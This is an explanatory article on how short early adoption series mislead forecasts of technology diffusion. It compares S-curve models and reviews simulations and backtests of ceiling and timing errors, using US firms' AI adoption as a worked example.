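# How often short early adoption series mislead forecasts of technology diffusion

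## What is an adoption series, and what does it mean to extrapolate one?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology through a population over time. Economists, marketing researchers and statistical agencies track it by repeatedly measuring adoption, which is the number or share of people, firms or machines that use the technology. These measurements form an adoption series. Usage varies a little between fields. For example, a column in Communications of the ACM uses "diffusion" for the spread of ideas about a technology and "adoption" for people's commitment to it in everyday practice.

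Governments, investors and companies often want to forecast a series that is only a few years old. The simplest method is naive extrapolation, which extends the recent trend, or a curve fitted to the series alone, without using outside information.

The Census Bureau asks US firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said they had was 3.7% in September 2023, according to the economist Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*, and 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag. The Bureau then broadened its question, which pushed the figure to about 18% and broke the series. Someone in September 2025 who wanted a figure for September 2030 could have extended the series along any of the paths below, which all run exactly through 3.7% and 10%. The S-curves are logistic curves, which level off at a ceiling.

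| Way of drawing the path | September 2024 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain every year (3.15 percentage points) | 6.9% | 26% |
| Same percentage growth every year (64%) | 6.1% | 120% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 20% | 6.5% | 20% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 40% | 6.2% | 35% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 80% | 6.1% | 54% |

In September 2024 the five paths lie within one percentage point of each other, but six years later they range from 20% of firms to an impossible 120%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports an actual reading of about 6% for September 2024 and growth of 68% over the following year. These data give almost no basis for choosing between the paths, so the forecast depends on which path the forecaster picks.

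### What the numbers count

Before extending a series, a forecaster has to know what it counts. Allen gives three figures for AI in the United States in late 2025: about 18% of firms had adopted it, about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

A series may also count users, sales or accumulated purchases. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on forecasting technologies, distinguishes stocks, such as the mobile phones in operation, from flows, such as the phones sold in a year. When most people already own a phone, first-time sales can fall while the number of owners is still rising, so a forecaster who treats sales as a measure of use would wrongly conclude that use is declining. Replacement purchases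 can cause the opposite error, because they keep sales up after the product has stopped gaining new users. Accumulated purchases can never fall, even if every buyer has stopped using the product.

Shares and quantities can also follow different trends. In Wagenvoort's data, gas and hydropower had roughly levelled off as shares of the world's useful energy, but the output of both kept growing by about 2% a year because total demand grew. A forecast that assumed a fixed ceiling on their output was too low. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) lists this kind of confusion between stocks, yearly additions and market shares among the recurring errors in reading S-curves.

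Most series record whether people or firms use a technology but leave out depth of use, which is how much they use it. Goldschlag compares a business that needs AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service, though both might count as users. Tabarrok reports that 64% of the firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to do so. The number of adopters can therefore rise quickly while the technology has little effect, or stay flat while existing users come to depend on it.

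### The logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves

No technology can grow by 64% a year indefinitely. Technologies that spread widely tend to follow an S-curve, in which adoption grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again until it levels off at a ceiling. Other writers call the ceiling the asymptote, the saturation level or the market potential. Adoption grows fastest at the inflection point.

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), an economist's account of how American farmers took up hybrid seed, brought S-curves into the study of technology. In Iowa the hybrid share of corn acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940, while the southern states started later and moved more slowly. Griliches fitted a curve to each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts and summarized the differences among them with three numbers: an origin (the date when the curve passed 10%), a slope and a ceiling.

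The curve was the logistic, which Pierre-François Verhulst had developed in 1838 to describe population growth:

Y = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

Here Y is adoption at time t, L is the ceiling, t0 is the date of the inflection point and k is the rate of growth while adoption is still tiny. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Long before t0 the exponential term is very large, so Y is close to zero and grows by a nearly constant percentage. At t0 the term equals 1, and Y is exactly half of L. Long after t0 the term approaches zero and Y approaches L. Adoption grows at a speed of k × Y × (1 - Y/L), where 1 - Y/L is the fraction of the ceiling that remains. Griliches explained the slowdown by noting that seed producers could expand their supply exponentially, but farmers would only ever plant so much corn. For Iowa, the two readings above and a ceiling of 100% imply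 a k of about 1, so early on the hybrid share was nearly tripling each year.

The formula also shows why "growth is slowing" is ambiguous: the yearly gain in percentage points can rise while the yearly growth rate falls. On the 80% curve in the table, the gain rises from about 6 percentage points in the first year after September 2025 to almost 11 in the fourth, while the growth rate falls from 58% to 32%.

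Griliches treated the fitted logistic curves as "a summary device, perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a simple average", not as a law. He also excluded every observation below 5% of the ceiling, because such small figures are prone to very large percentage errors. A forecaster with a young series may have only observations this small.

Frank Bass, a marketing analyst, added an account of why people adopt in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Some people buy a new product on their own initiative, and others buy because they see that many people already have it. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, the Bass model sets the speed of adoption at (1 - F) × (p + qF). Here 1 - F is the share who have yet to buy, and the innovation parameter p is the rate at which they buy unprompted. The imitation parameter q is multiplied by F, so the effect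 of imitation grows as more people buy. Multiplying F by the market potential m gives the number of buyers. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve, but adoption can't start without an initial buyer.

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, where it predicted the size and date of peak sales well, and then used it for a long-range forecast of colour television sales. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the time to peak sales, ln(q/p) / (p + q), where ln is the natural logarithm. The result depends heavily on the earliest buyers. With invented values of 0.02 for p and 0.4 for q, sales peak after about seven years. Halving p to 0.01, a change of about one potential buyer in a hundred in the first year, delays the peak to about nine years.

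The Gompertz curve is older than either. Benjamin Gompertz devised it in 1825 for human mortality, and researchers later applied it to tumours, bacteria and technologies. Its formula is Y = L × exp(-exp(-k(t - t0))). A logistic curve is symmetric, with its inflection point at 50% of the ceiling, whereas a Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point at about 37% and then approaches the ceiling slowly. Its percentage growth rate falls from the start, while that of a logistic curve is nearly constant at first. A Gompertz curve through the same two AI readings, with the same 80% ceiling, gives 37% of firms in September 2030, compared with 54% for the logistic.

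Past experience doesn't show which curve to use, either. Wagenvoort reviewed studies comparing the curves and found that US mobile phones and tractors followed the logistic more closely, cars in the Netherlands followed the Gompertz more closely, and no curve fit best in general.

### How a forecast misleads, and by how much

A forecast can have the wrong ceiling. If someone expects 80% of firms to use AI and adoption stops at 20%, the error grows until adoption levels off, and then it remains. This error is also the hardest to detect from early data, because curves with very different ceilings start out almost alike.

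Griliches (1960) described a diffusion pattern by its starting date, relative speed and final level. A forecaster can get the final level right and still miss the other two. If AI use followed the 80% curve, a forecaster who placed the same curve three years late would predict 24% for September 2030 instead of 54%. That is a serious error for anyone planning for 2030, even though both curves eventually reach the same level.

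Finally, a forecast can get the direction wrong, predicting a rise when adoption falls. None of the formulas above can produce a fall once adoption has started rising. Wagenvoort notes that telegrams and steamships went through a full life cycle, including decline, and removes the declining years before fitting because S-curve models can't represent them. Constant percentage growth can't represent them either, because a series that rises at the start keeps rising forever.

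To compare the size of errors across cases as different as corn and telephones, forecasters use the log error, the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome. If the outcome is 10%, a forecast of 20% has a log error of ln(2), about +0.7, and a forecast of 5% has a log error of about -0.7. The two errors are the same size on this scale, although the first forecast is 100% too high and the second is 50% too low. Dropping the sign gives the absolute log error. Raising e to the absolute log error gives the factor by which the forecast was off, so 0.1 means being off by about 10%, 0.7 by a factor of two, 1.1 by a factor of three and 2.3 by a factor of ten. A log error of 1 is a factor of 2.7, which is larger than the factor of two that a 100% overestimate would be.

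### A simple test for the historical cases

When a technology's later history is known, a small backtest can show whether its early figures would have misled forecasters. A backtest is a forecast made from only the early part of a known history and scored against the rest. This one uses up to the first five points of a series to project adoption about five years past the last of them. One projection repeats the average yearly gain between the first and last of those points, and the other repeats the average yearly percentage growth. A projection counts as misleading if it is more than double or less than half the actual figure, or if it shows adoption rising when it fell, or falling when it rose.

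The AI series can illustrate the test, using invented outcomes. If firms followed the S-curve with the 40% ceiling, 35% of them would be using AI in September 2030. The constant-gain projection of 26% would pass, off by a factor of 1.3, and the constant-growth projection of 120% would fail, off by a factor of 3.5. On the 80% curve, the outcome would be 54% and both projections would fail, the first too low by a factor of 2.1 and the second too high by a factor of 2.2. Both methods can therefore fail on the same series without any unusual event in its history.

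Projections that assume constant percentage growth are also very sensitive to where the series begins. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, a Census Bureau study, reports AI use at 5.4% in February 2024. Starting from that reading instead of the 3.7% of five months earlier lowers the constant-growth projection for September 2030 from 120% to 70%, but lowers the constant-gain projection only from 26% to about 25%. Early percentage growth is large mostly because it is measured from a small base, and compounding carries any quirk in the first reading into every later year.

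The factor-of-two threshold is a convention with no special mathematical basis. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to describe the accuracy of its forecasts, but a company building a factory might find an error of 30% ruinous. The threshold also affects high and low adoption shares differently. Once more than half of a population has adopted, no forecast of 100% or less can be too high by a factor of two. When only 1% has adopted, a forecast of 2.5% fails the test even though it is off by just 1.5 percentage points. A pass or fail near the threshold therefore means little unless the size of the error is also reported.

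## Why do early figures say so little about where adoption will level off?

The S-curves drawn through the two AI readings separated because they had different ceilings. One more reading between the two would not have shown which ceiling was right. To see why with rounder numbers, suppose 1% of people use a technology in year 0 and 4% use it in year 4. Logistic curves with ceilings of 25% and 90% both pass exactly through these readings, and constant growth of 41% a year fits them too.

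| Year | Ceiling of 25% | Ceiling of 90% | Constant growth of 41% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.44% | 1.42% | 1.41% |
| 2 | 2.04% | 2.01% | 2.00% |
| 3 | 2.88% | 2.84% | 2.83% |
| 4 | 4.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| 8 | 11.6% | 14.5% | 16% |
| 12 | 20.0% | 39.9% | 64% |
| 20 | 24.7% | 83.9% | 1,024% |

In years 1 to 3, the S-curves that level off at 25% and 90% are less than 0.05 percentage points apart. By year 12 the 90% curve is twice as high as the 25% curve, and by year 20 it is more than three times as high.

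An ordinary survey could not detect the early gap. If 3% of a population uses a technology, a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points (at 95% confidence), more than 25 times the largest gap in those years. Telling the curves apart in year 3 would take about 700,000 respondents, even if the readings for years 0 and 4 were perfect. With 1,000 respondents a year, the gap first exceeds the margin of error in year 8, when the 25% curve has almost reached its inflection point.

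### Where the information about the ceiling sits

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate is k × (1 - Y/L), where Y is adoption and L is the ceiling. While Y is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1 whatever the ceiling is, so early figures give a good estimate of k and almost no information about L. The ceiling affects the data only through how much growth has already slowed. On the curve with a 25% ceiling, yearly growth falls from 44% in the first year to 39% in the fourth, while on the curve with a 90% ceiling it falls from 42% to 41%. A forecaster has to tell those two slowdowns apart to choose between the ceilings.

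Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that very different values of an unknown quantity produce practically the same data. Determining a logistic curve takes at least three readings. If a year 2 reading of 2.5% is added to the 1% and the 4%, the only logistic curve through all three points has a ceiling of 5%. A reading of 2.2% implies a ceiling of 8%, 2.04% implies 28%, and 2.01% implies about 100%. At exactly 2%, the growth rate hasn't slowed, so there is no ceiling to find, and below 2% the growth rate is rising and no logistic curve fits. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.9 points at this level, so it could easily return any of these readings.

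Even this faint signal depends on assuming that the curve is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, consider a technology whose adoption grows exponentially until it reaches half the ceiling. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so a forecaster could not tell them apart even with unlimited, error-free readings. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will still produce a ceiling, but the number will come from the choice of formula, and Sandberg and colleagues call the resulting confidence spurious.

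In one model of contagion, the early data come mostly from a small group. Group A is one-tenth of the population and group B is the rest. In one version, 30% of group A and 80% of group B were immune. In the other, 10% of group A and nobody in group B was immune, but people in group B took ten days to become infectious. The case counts in the two versions matched for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. Technology adoption may work similarly, since the first users are often enthusiasts and the ceiling depends on everyone else. If the two groups behave differently, forecasters can't infer how everyone else will behave from a good fit to the enthusiasts.

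### Fitting curves whose ceiling is already known

A simulation can measure how much this distorts estimates of the ceiling, because the person running it knows the true value. Wagenvoort generated 10,000 logistic series of fifty yearly readings each, with a random error of roughly 10% in each reading, and then estimated the ceiling from the readings alone. If L is the true ceiling, ln(Y / (L - Y)) rises in a straight line over time, so the fitting method tries many values of L and keeps the one that gives the straightest line.

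When the last reading stood at 5% of the true ceiling, the median simulated forecaster estimated the ceiling at about 40% of its true level, a log error of about -0.9. The middle half of the estimates ran from 20% to 55%, so three-quarters were 55% or lower. The median fit also placed the inflection point too early, at seven years away when it was really ten.

Many forecasters instead use ordinary non-linear least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the readings. Its median estimate was better, at about 0.7 of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The method treats an error of a given size as equally likely at every level of adoption, but the errors in these series grew as adoption grew. Occasional estimates reached fifty times the true ceiling, so the average forecast was far too high even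 though the typical forecast was too low. The better median is little help to a forecaster with one series, because that forecaster gets only one estimate, which could fall anywhere in this range.

Estimates of the ceiling were biased downward until the series covered 30% to 40% of the curve. Forecasters can't use that threshold to decide when to trust a fit, because they would need to know the ceiling to work out how much of the curve has passed. In the simulation, a forecaster who had seen 5% of the curve and accepted the median estimate would believe that adoption had already reached 12.5% of its ceiling. A quarter of the forecasters would put it at 25% or more.

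The bias also depends on the shape of the curve, the errors and the number of readings. With Gompertz curves, it disappeared by the time adoption reached about 20% of the ceiling. It almost vanished when the errors were small and strictly proportional to adoption. When the errors were five times as large as in the main simulation, it reversed, and with only twenty readings the median estimate of the ceiling was too high even near the end of the curve. This matters in practice because Wagenvoort estimated that errors in real series for solar power capacity and electric cars were about four to five times as large as the simulated ones. There is therefore stronger evidence that the ceiling is hard to estimate than that the estimates will err in a particular direction.

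Baek, Farias and colleagues proved in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. In a Bass model with N eventual adopters, no unbiased method (one whose estimates are right on average) can estimate N reliably until roughly N^(2/3) people have adopted. With a million eventual adopters, that is about 10,000 people, ignoring a constant factor.

If imitation drives adoption, the number of users grows exponentially at first. In a market of a million people, reaching 10,000 users, or 1% of the market, takes two-thirds as long as reaching a million would at the same growth rate. New adoptions peak at about the time that pure exponential growth would have reached the whole market. Because the ceiling barely slows growth while users are such a small share of the market, it can't be estimated for at least the first two-thirds of the time to the peak.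 That fraction is smaller when many people adopt without imitating others.

This limit is a best case for the forecaster. It assumes that the Bass model is exactly right, that the forecaster already knows the rate of imitation and that the time of every adoption is recorded. In this case the only noise comes from the random timing of individual decisions, which averages out in a large market. A recession or a price cut affects everyone at once and doesn't average out, which helps explain why the forecasts in Wagenvoort's simulations needed data from much more than 1% of the curve.

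Baek and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon product reviews, as a stand-in for purchases, and on records of flu-like illness, which follows a closely related model. Two-thirds of the way to the peak of a flu season, about half of their forecasts of the peak were off by more than 50%. When they supplied the true size of the affected population and estimated only the speed of spread, almost 90% of the forecasts were within 50%. A forecaster who can get the ceiling from another source can therefore avoid most of these large errors.

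### Having few readings and being early on the curve

An adoption series can be short because it has few data points or because the technology is still near the start of its curve. These often occur together but cause different errors. Having few points mainly adds scatter to the estimates, since each random error has more influence on the fit. Being early on the curve adds bias, because adoption hasn't yet reached the part of the curve that would show the ceiling.

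Wagenvoort separated the effect of the number of readings from that of position on the curve by varying the first while holding the second fixed. At 5% of the ceiling, using 100 readings instead of 50 narrowed the spread of the estimates but did not solve the problem. Fifty readings that reached 20% of the ceiling were more useful because they included some of the slowdown. The 50 readings in the main simulation equal 50 years of annual data, more than a forecaster of a new technology is likely to have.

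Measuring more often doesn't help much either. A survey that runs every two weeks collects fifty readings in less than two years, enough for a precise estimate of the current growth rate. But if adoption went from 3% to 5% in that time, all fifty readings fall within that narrow range.

Having only a few readings can itself distort a forecast. In a test by Sandberg and colleagues, the true ceiling was 1, and a forecaster saw five noisy readings, the last taken when adoption stood at about 0.27. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88. When the forecaster already knew the true growth rate, the average rose to 1.04, though individual estimates varied slightly more (a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.14). The test was lenient because it ruled out any ceiling above 2 from the start. Knowing the growth rate removed most of the average error here, but a single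 forecast could still be well off.

### Ceilings that move as the data arrive

Marketing researchers had the same problem decades earlier, when they refitted the Bass model to a product each year and the estimates kept changing. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, noted that the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters by the last period observed. If the data ended at 10 million buyers, the model tended to estimate a total market not far above 10 million.

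They then fitted the model to twelve innovations, adding one later observation at a time. On average, each 10% rise in cumulative adoption went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated ceiling on adoption, a fall of about 10% in the estimated strength of imitation, and a rise of about 15% in the estimated rate of unprompted adoption. If the ceiling estimate kept rising at that rate while adoption doubled, it would increase by about 40%.

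Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from the Bass model itself, so that neither a wrong model nor a growing market could explain any drift in the estimates. The estimates still drifted by about as much as they had for the real products. Under conditions typical of marketing work, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the strength of imitation 30% too high. These errors go together because a small market that fills quickly and a large market that fills slowly can both match the same early data. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, when there were fewer data points and when less of the curve had been observed.

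The estimates don't always drift in this direction. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, showed that the direction depends on the skew of the true curve, meaning how its adopters are spread over time. They generated data from a more general model that contains the Bass model as a special case, and compared the results with twelve real series. When the true curve had a longer tail of late adopters than a Bass curve, the estimated strength of imitation rose as data arrived, while the estimated rate of unprompted adoption and the estimated ceiling fell. When the true curve was skewed the other way, all three drifts reversed, and the ceiling rose over time as it had for Van Den Bulte and Lilien.

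Someone with a young series can't observe this skew, because it depends largely on people who haven't adopted yet. Bemmaor and Lee's work therefore weakens any general rule that early estimates of the ceiling are too low. But when they generated data from the Bass model, the estimated ceiling rose as data arrived, so early estimates are still normally too low when the fitted curve has the right shape.

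A more flexible formula can match more shapes, but its extra parameters have to be estimated from the same readings. Van Den Bulte and Lilien tried this on six innovations and found that the extra parameters made the estimates drift more. On Bemmaor and Lee's real series, their general model forecast better than the Bass model one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three periods.

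### Why the fitted curve tends to end low and constant growth ends high

A logistic curve at 5% of its ceiling has lost only 5% of its initial growth rate. If it began by growing at 30% a year, it is now growing at 28.5%, and ordinary measurement error can hide a change that small. When a fitted curve bends noticeably this early, it is usually following a chance dip in the latest readings. Only a nearby ceiling would produce a bend that large, so the fitted ceiling is low. After a chance rise, the fitted ceiling is enormous or stops at whatever upper limit the user has set. This may be one reason the same method can produce many estimates that are too low and some that are far too high.

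Theodore Modis, a forecaster who had fitted some 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years, reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, Modis fits each series several times with different weights on the readings and keeps the highest ceiling. A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates made this way was still 18% too low ten years later. That was within the expected error, because simulations by Modis and a colleague suggest that when the data cover half the curve and each reading is uncertain by 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by about 20% either way at 95% confidence.

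Sandberg and colleagues describe the same tendency in terms of timing. Fits made before the inflection point tend to place it close to the present, and because a logistic curve's inflection point lies at half its ceiling, the estimated ceiling is about twice the current level. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows sharply while adoption is still low, in which case it could be an upper bound. They found that forecasts of oil production similarly tended to put the peak too early, though not all of these forecasts came from fitting S-curves. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert put the world peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise.

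A forecast of constant percentage growth errs in the opposite direction because it leaves out the slowdown. It is equivalent to an S-curve with an infinite ceiling, so it will be too high if growth later slows. In the table, it lies above both S-curves in every year after year 4, and it would lie above any other curve through the same two readings whose percentage growth kept falling. It would be too low only if percentage growth rose, for example because the product became much better or cheaper.

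The errors of the two methods also grow at different speeds. A technology like the one in Wagenvoort's main simulation, which starts at 5% of its ceiling and initially grows at a continuous rate of nearly 30% a year, reaches 19% of the ceiling after five years. Constant growth at the initial rate predicts 22%, and the median fitted S-curve is also still close to the truth. After ten years the technology has reached about half its ceiling, while constant growth predicts almost all of it. After twenty years constant growth predicts about twenty times the ceiling, whereas the median fitted curve has levelled off at 40% of it.

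## How far off are early forecasts of technologies that did spread?

The largest test on real technologies is a backtest by Wagenvoort, François Lafond, Joel Dyer and J. Doyne Farmer in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, which is also a chapter of Wagenvoort's thesis. It covers 120 technologies whose use had nearly levelled off, from twelfth-century monasteries to household internet access. Forecasts of later use made when a technology stood at 5% of its ceiling were typically off by a factor of about 2.5, and those made at half its ceiling were typically off by a factor of 1.4.

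### How the 120-technology backtest worked

The team collected 1,362 adoption series from academic papers, public databases, government reports and industry publications. Many covered the same technology in different countries, so there were 339 distinct technologies. Scoring an early forecast of a technology's ceiling requires early data and a technology that has nearly reached that ceiling. Most of the series failed one of these requirements.

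| Filter | Series left |
|---|---|
| All series collected | 1,362 |
| At least ten readings | 958 |
| Reached 80% of the estimated ceiling | 668 |
| At least five readings below 35% of the ceiling | 457 |
| One series for each technology | 155 |
| No series with erratic data or no clear ceiling | 121 |
| No near-duplicates (a polio vaccine series closely tracked another vaccine) | 120 |

The remaining technologies include 30 in industry, 19 in transport, 19 in agriculture, 17 in health and 15 in energy. The team defined "technology" loosely enough to include Japanese beer production and British primary school enrolment.

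They then estimated each technology's ceiling from its complete series and cut the series where adoption had reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of that ceiling. Each cut is a forecast origin, and a forecast required at least five readings before it. Only 68 technologies had at least five readings below 5% of the ceiling, while all 120 did below 50%.

The team preferred the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which biologists first used for the growth of organisms. Its percentage growth rate is k × (1 - (Y/L)^β), where Y is adoption, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. Setting β to 1 gives the logistic curve. The team set β to 2/3 for every technology, which makes growth slow sooner than on a logistic curve. When adoption reaches 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is about 14% below its initial value, compared with 5% for a logistic. The inflection point is at about 46% of the ceiling.

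They fitted the curve with a Bayesian method. This starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of each unknown, and shifts probability towards the values that fit the data best. They used the same prior for every technology, with half its probability on ceilings more than about 60 times the latest reading. This makes the fit less likely to place the ceiling just above the last data point. For each technology they drew 10,000 plausible curves from the updated distribution, adjusted them to pass through the latest reading and used the median as the forecast.

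### How large the errors were

The team scored each forecast at every adoption level the technology later reached. The table gives the median error across technologies, averaged over those levels. The last column shows the typical direction of the error, where negative numbers mean the forecasts were too low.

| Forecast origin (share of ceiling) | Median absolute log error | Off by a factor of about | Median signed log error |
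|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 2.5 | -0.07 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 2.1 | +0.07 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.75 | +0.11 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 1.4 | +0.30 |

Forecasts from the 5% origin were too high about as often as they were too low. Forecasts from the 50% origin were usually too high, by about 35% at the median.

The error also depends on how far ahead the forecast is for. When forecasts were made at 5% of a technology's ceiling, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.45 when the technology reached 10% of its ceiling, by 2.5 at 25% and by 2.8 at 50%. The error then fell slightly, to a factor of 2.4 at the ceiling. Suppose factories will eventually install 10 million of some machine, and a forecaster makes a projection when they have installed 500,000. For the year when the real total reaches 5 million, a forecast with the median error would be about 1.8 million if it was too low or 13.9 million if it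 was too high.

Wagenvoort and co-authors describe errors from the 5% origin as typically below 100%, or within a factor of two. Their tables show somewhat larger errors. They may have read a log error of 1 as an error of 100%, when it means being off by a factor of 2.7. When forecasts are grouped by years ahead instead of adoption level, the median log error was between roughly 0.7 and 0.9 for forecasts from about five to thirty years ahead, which is a factor of 2.0 to 2.5. At least half of these forecasts were therefore off by a factor of two or more. The average error was larger than the median because the method missed a few technologies badly. For forecasts of the final level, the average log error was 1.09, or a factor of three.

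Some of this error is unavoidable because adoption varies randomly from year to year. The team estimated that even a forecaster who knew the right curve would have a log error of about 0.25 when a technology is at 5% of its ceiling. They also simulated series that followed their curve except for random noise, using each technology's own growth rate and noise level. Once adoption passed about 15% of the ceiling, forecasts were clearly worse for the real technologies than for the simulated ones, because real technologies depart from the curve in ways that random variation doesn't capture.

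The choice of curve mattered less than the forecast origin. From 5% of the ceiling, the median log error was 1.05 for the logistic, 1.01 for the Gompertz and 0.90 for the Bertalanffy–Richards curve. The Gompertz did best from every later origin, with median errors of 0.63 at 10%, 0.38 at 25% and 0.26 at 50%. The team still rejected it, because its forecasts from 5% were typically only about half the outcome and its prediction intervals were poor. They argue that its tendency to forecast too low cancels some of the overshooting that noise causes, which makes its errors look smaller. These are good reasons to avoid the Gompertz for early forecasts or for estimating a range, but it was still the best choice for a single-number forecast from 25% of the ceiling onwards.

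Surprisingly, forecasts of the level near the ceiling were more accurate when made at 5% of the ceiling than at 10% or 25%, even though the later forecasts used more data. The team suspects that the prior caused this. At 5%, the true ceiling is 20 times the latest reading, but at 25% it is only four times, and the prior still gives most of its weight to ceilings far above that. Errors grew when the team made the prior vaguer, and errors in the 5% forecasts fell substantially when the prior was matched to the technology's stage of adoption. Part of the accuracy therefore came from assumptions about the ceiling that the early readings alone could not have supplied. A forecaster working in real time would also have to judge the stage of adoption from those same readings.

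### Forecasts with a known ceiling still ran late

Wagenvoort and co-authors also tested timing separately from the ceiling. They set each technology's ceiling to the value estimated from its full history and used the method to forecast only the years in which adoption would reach a quarter, half, three-quarters and 90% of that ceiling. The table shows the median number of years by which the forecast date was too late.

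| Data used | Technologies | 25% of ceiling | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% of the ceiling | 56 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Below 10% of the ceiling | 86 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Every median is positive, so the technologies typically spread faster than their early readings implied. The two rows cover different groups, because 30 of the technologies had too few readings below 2.5%. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore come from which technologies they include.

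The lateness fits another result from the main backtest. From the 5% origin, the method's estimate of the initial growth rate k was typically only about 75% of the estimate from the full history. On the team's curve, a technology with a k of 0.2 takes about 18 years to go from 5% to 50% of its ceiling, but a forecaster who estimated k at 0.15 would expect it to take 24. In simulated series the estimate was 94% of the true value, so the team suspects that early data on real technologies vary in ways their noise model doesn't describe.

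Underestimating growth explains only part of the total error. When the team simulated technologies with known ceilings and growth rates estimated 25% too low, the median log error at the halfway point was 0.40, a factor of 1.5. The real forecasts from 5% had a median log error of 1.02 at that point. Not knowing the ceiling probably accounts for much of the difference. It may also explain why the main forecasts from 5% were not too low overall, since a prior that favours high ceilings would push them up while underestimated growth pulled them down.

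Supplying a ceiling helps only if it is roughly right. In *An Evaluation of the Extended Logistic, Simple Logistic, and Gompertz Models*, Trappey and Wu fitted curves to data on four products and services in Taiwan, holding back the last five readings of each. One was ADSL (internet access over telephone lines), with quarterly data from 2000 to 2006. With the ceiling set at 100%, the logistic missed the last five quarters by an average of 28 percentage points. The average error fell to 17 points with a ceiling of 50% and to 8 points with a ceiling of 30%. For colour televisions and telephones, where a ceiling of 100% was plainly right, every method missed by less than 2 points. ADSL was already levelling off when these forecasts began, and they covered only a little over a year. A wrong ceiling could cause much larger errors in an early, long-range forecast.

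### Prediction intervals were too narrow

A forecaster can account for large errors by giving a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Good 68% intervals should contain the outcome about 68% of the time.

Wagenvoort's team calculated 68% intervals for the year in which each technology would reach half its ceiling, using data from below 10% of the ceiling and supplying the ceiling itself. Only 33% of the intervals contained the actual year, and intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 45%. The intervals would be wider if the ceiling were uncertain, but the team's main forecasts were also overconfident. Too many outcomes landed near or above the top of the forecast range because adoption grew faster than the median forecast.

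The team corrected for this by widening the intervals based on past errors. The correction leaves the median forecast unchanged and moves the upper limit further than the lower one. For a forecast of 10 with a range of 5 to 20, made at 10% of the ceiling, the widened range is about 3 to 66. The widened intervals were still too narrow for forecasting dates, even though the team had tuned the correction on these same technologies. For the halfway year, the 68% intervals contained 55% of the outcomes and the 90% intervals contained 76%. The team had tuned the correction to forecasts of the level of adoption, where it worked better, and the results there were about as good when they left each technology out of the tuning in turn.

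The intervals needed almost no stretching for simulated series that followed the team's curve exactly, so the method was handling uncertainty about the curve's parameters reasonably well. It didn't account for the possibility that a real technology wouldn't follow the curve. Any interval calculated from a single fitted curve has the same gap.

Forecast ranges can become very wide when the forecaster accounts for this. Solar power's growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential. After stretching, the team's 90% interval put solar in 2024 at between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling, with a median of 2.2%. Solar panels supplied about 1.9 trillion kilowatt-hours of useful energy that year, so the interval implies a ceiling of about 14 trillion to 630 trillion a year. The world currently uses about 80 trillion a year from all sources. Wind power's growth has started to slow, and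 its interval is much narrower, at 12% to 63% of its ceiling.

The team's median forecast for solar generation in 2050 is about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours, with a 90% interval from 13 to 470. The interval is wide, but most of the scenarios in the latest climate assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still fall below it. When the team made an earlier version of the forecast from data up to 2010, the later readings all fell in the upper part of the 95% interval, and the 2024 reading was just below its upper limit.

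### Forecasts made after the halfway point

A second study of technologies that have finished spreading seems to point the other way. In *In Situ Technological Innovation Diffusion Rate Accuracy Assessment*, Parvin, Beruvides and Tercero-Gómez (2022) studied 42 US consumer technologies, including refrigerators, colour televisions and smartphones. They fitted Bass and logistic curves to the data up to 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of each technology's final adoption level. They then compared each curve's peak speed of adoption, the most percentage points it gains in a year, with that of a curve fitted to the whole history.

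| Data used, up to | Bass: median error | Bass: middle half of errors | Logistic: median error | Logistic: middle half of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of final level | +1% | -11% to +24% | +14% | -4% to +38% |
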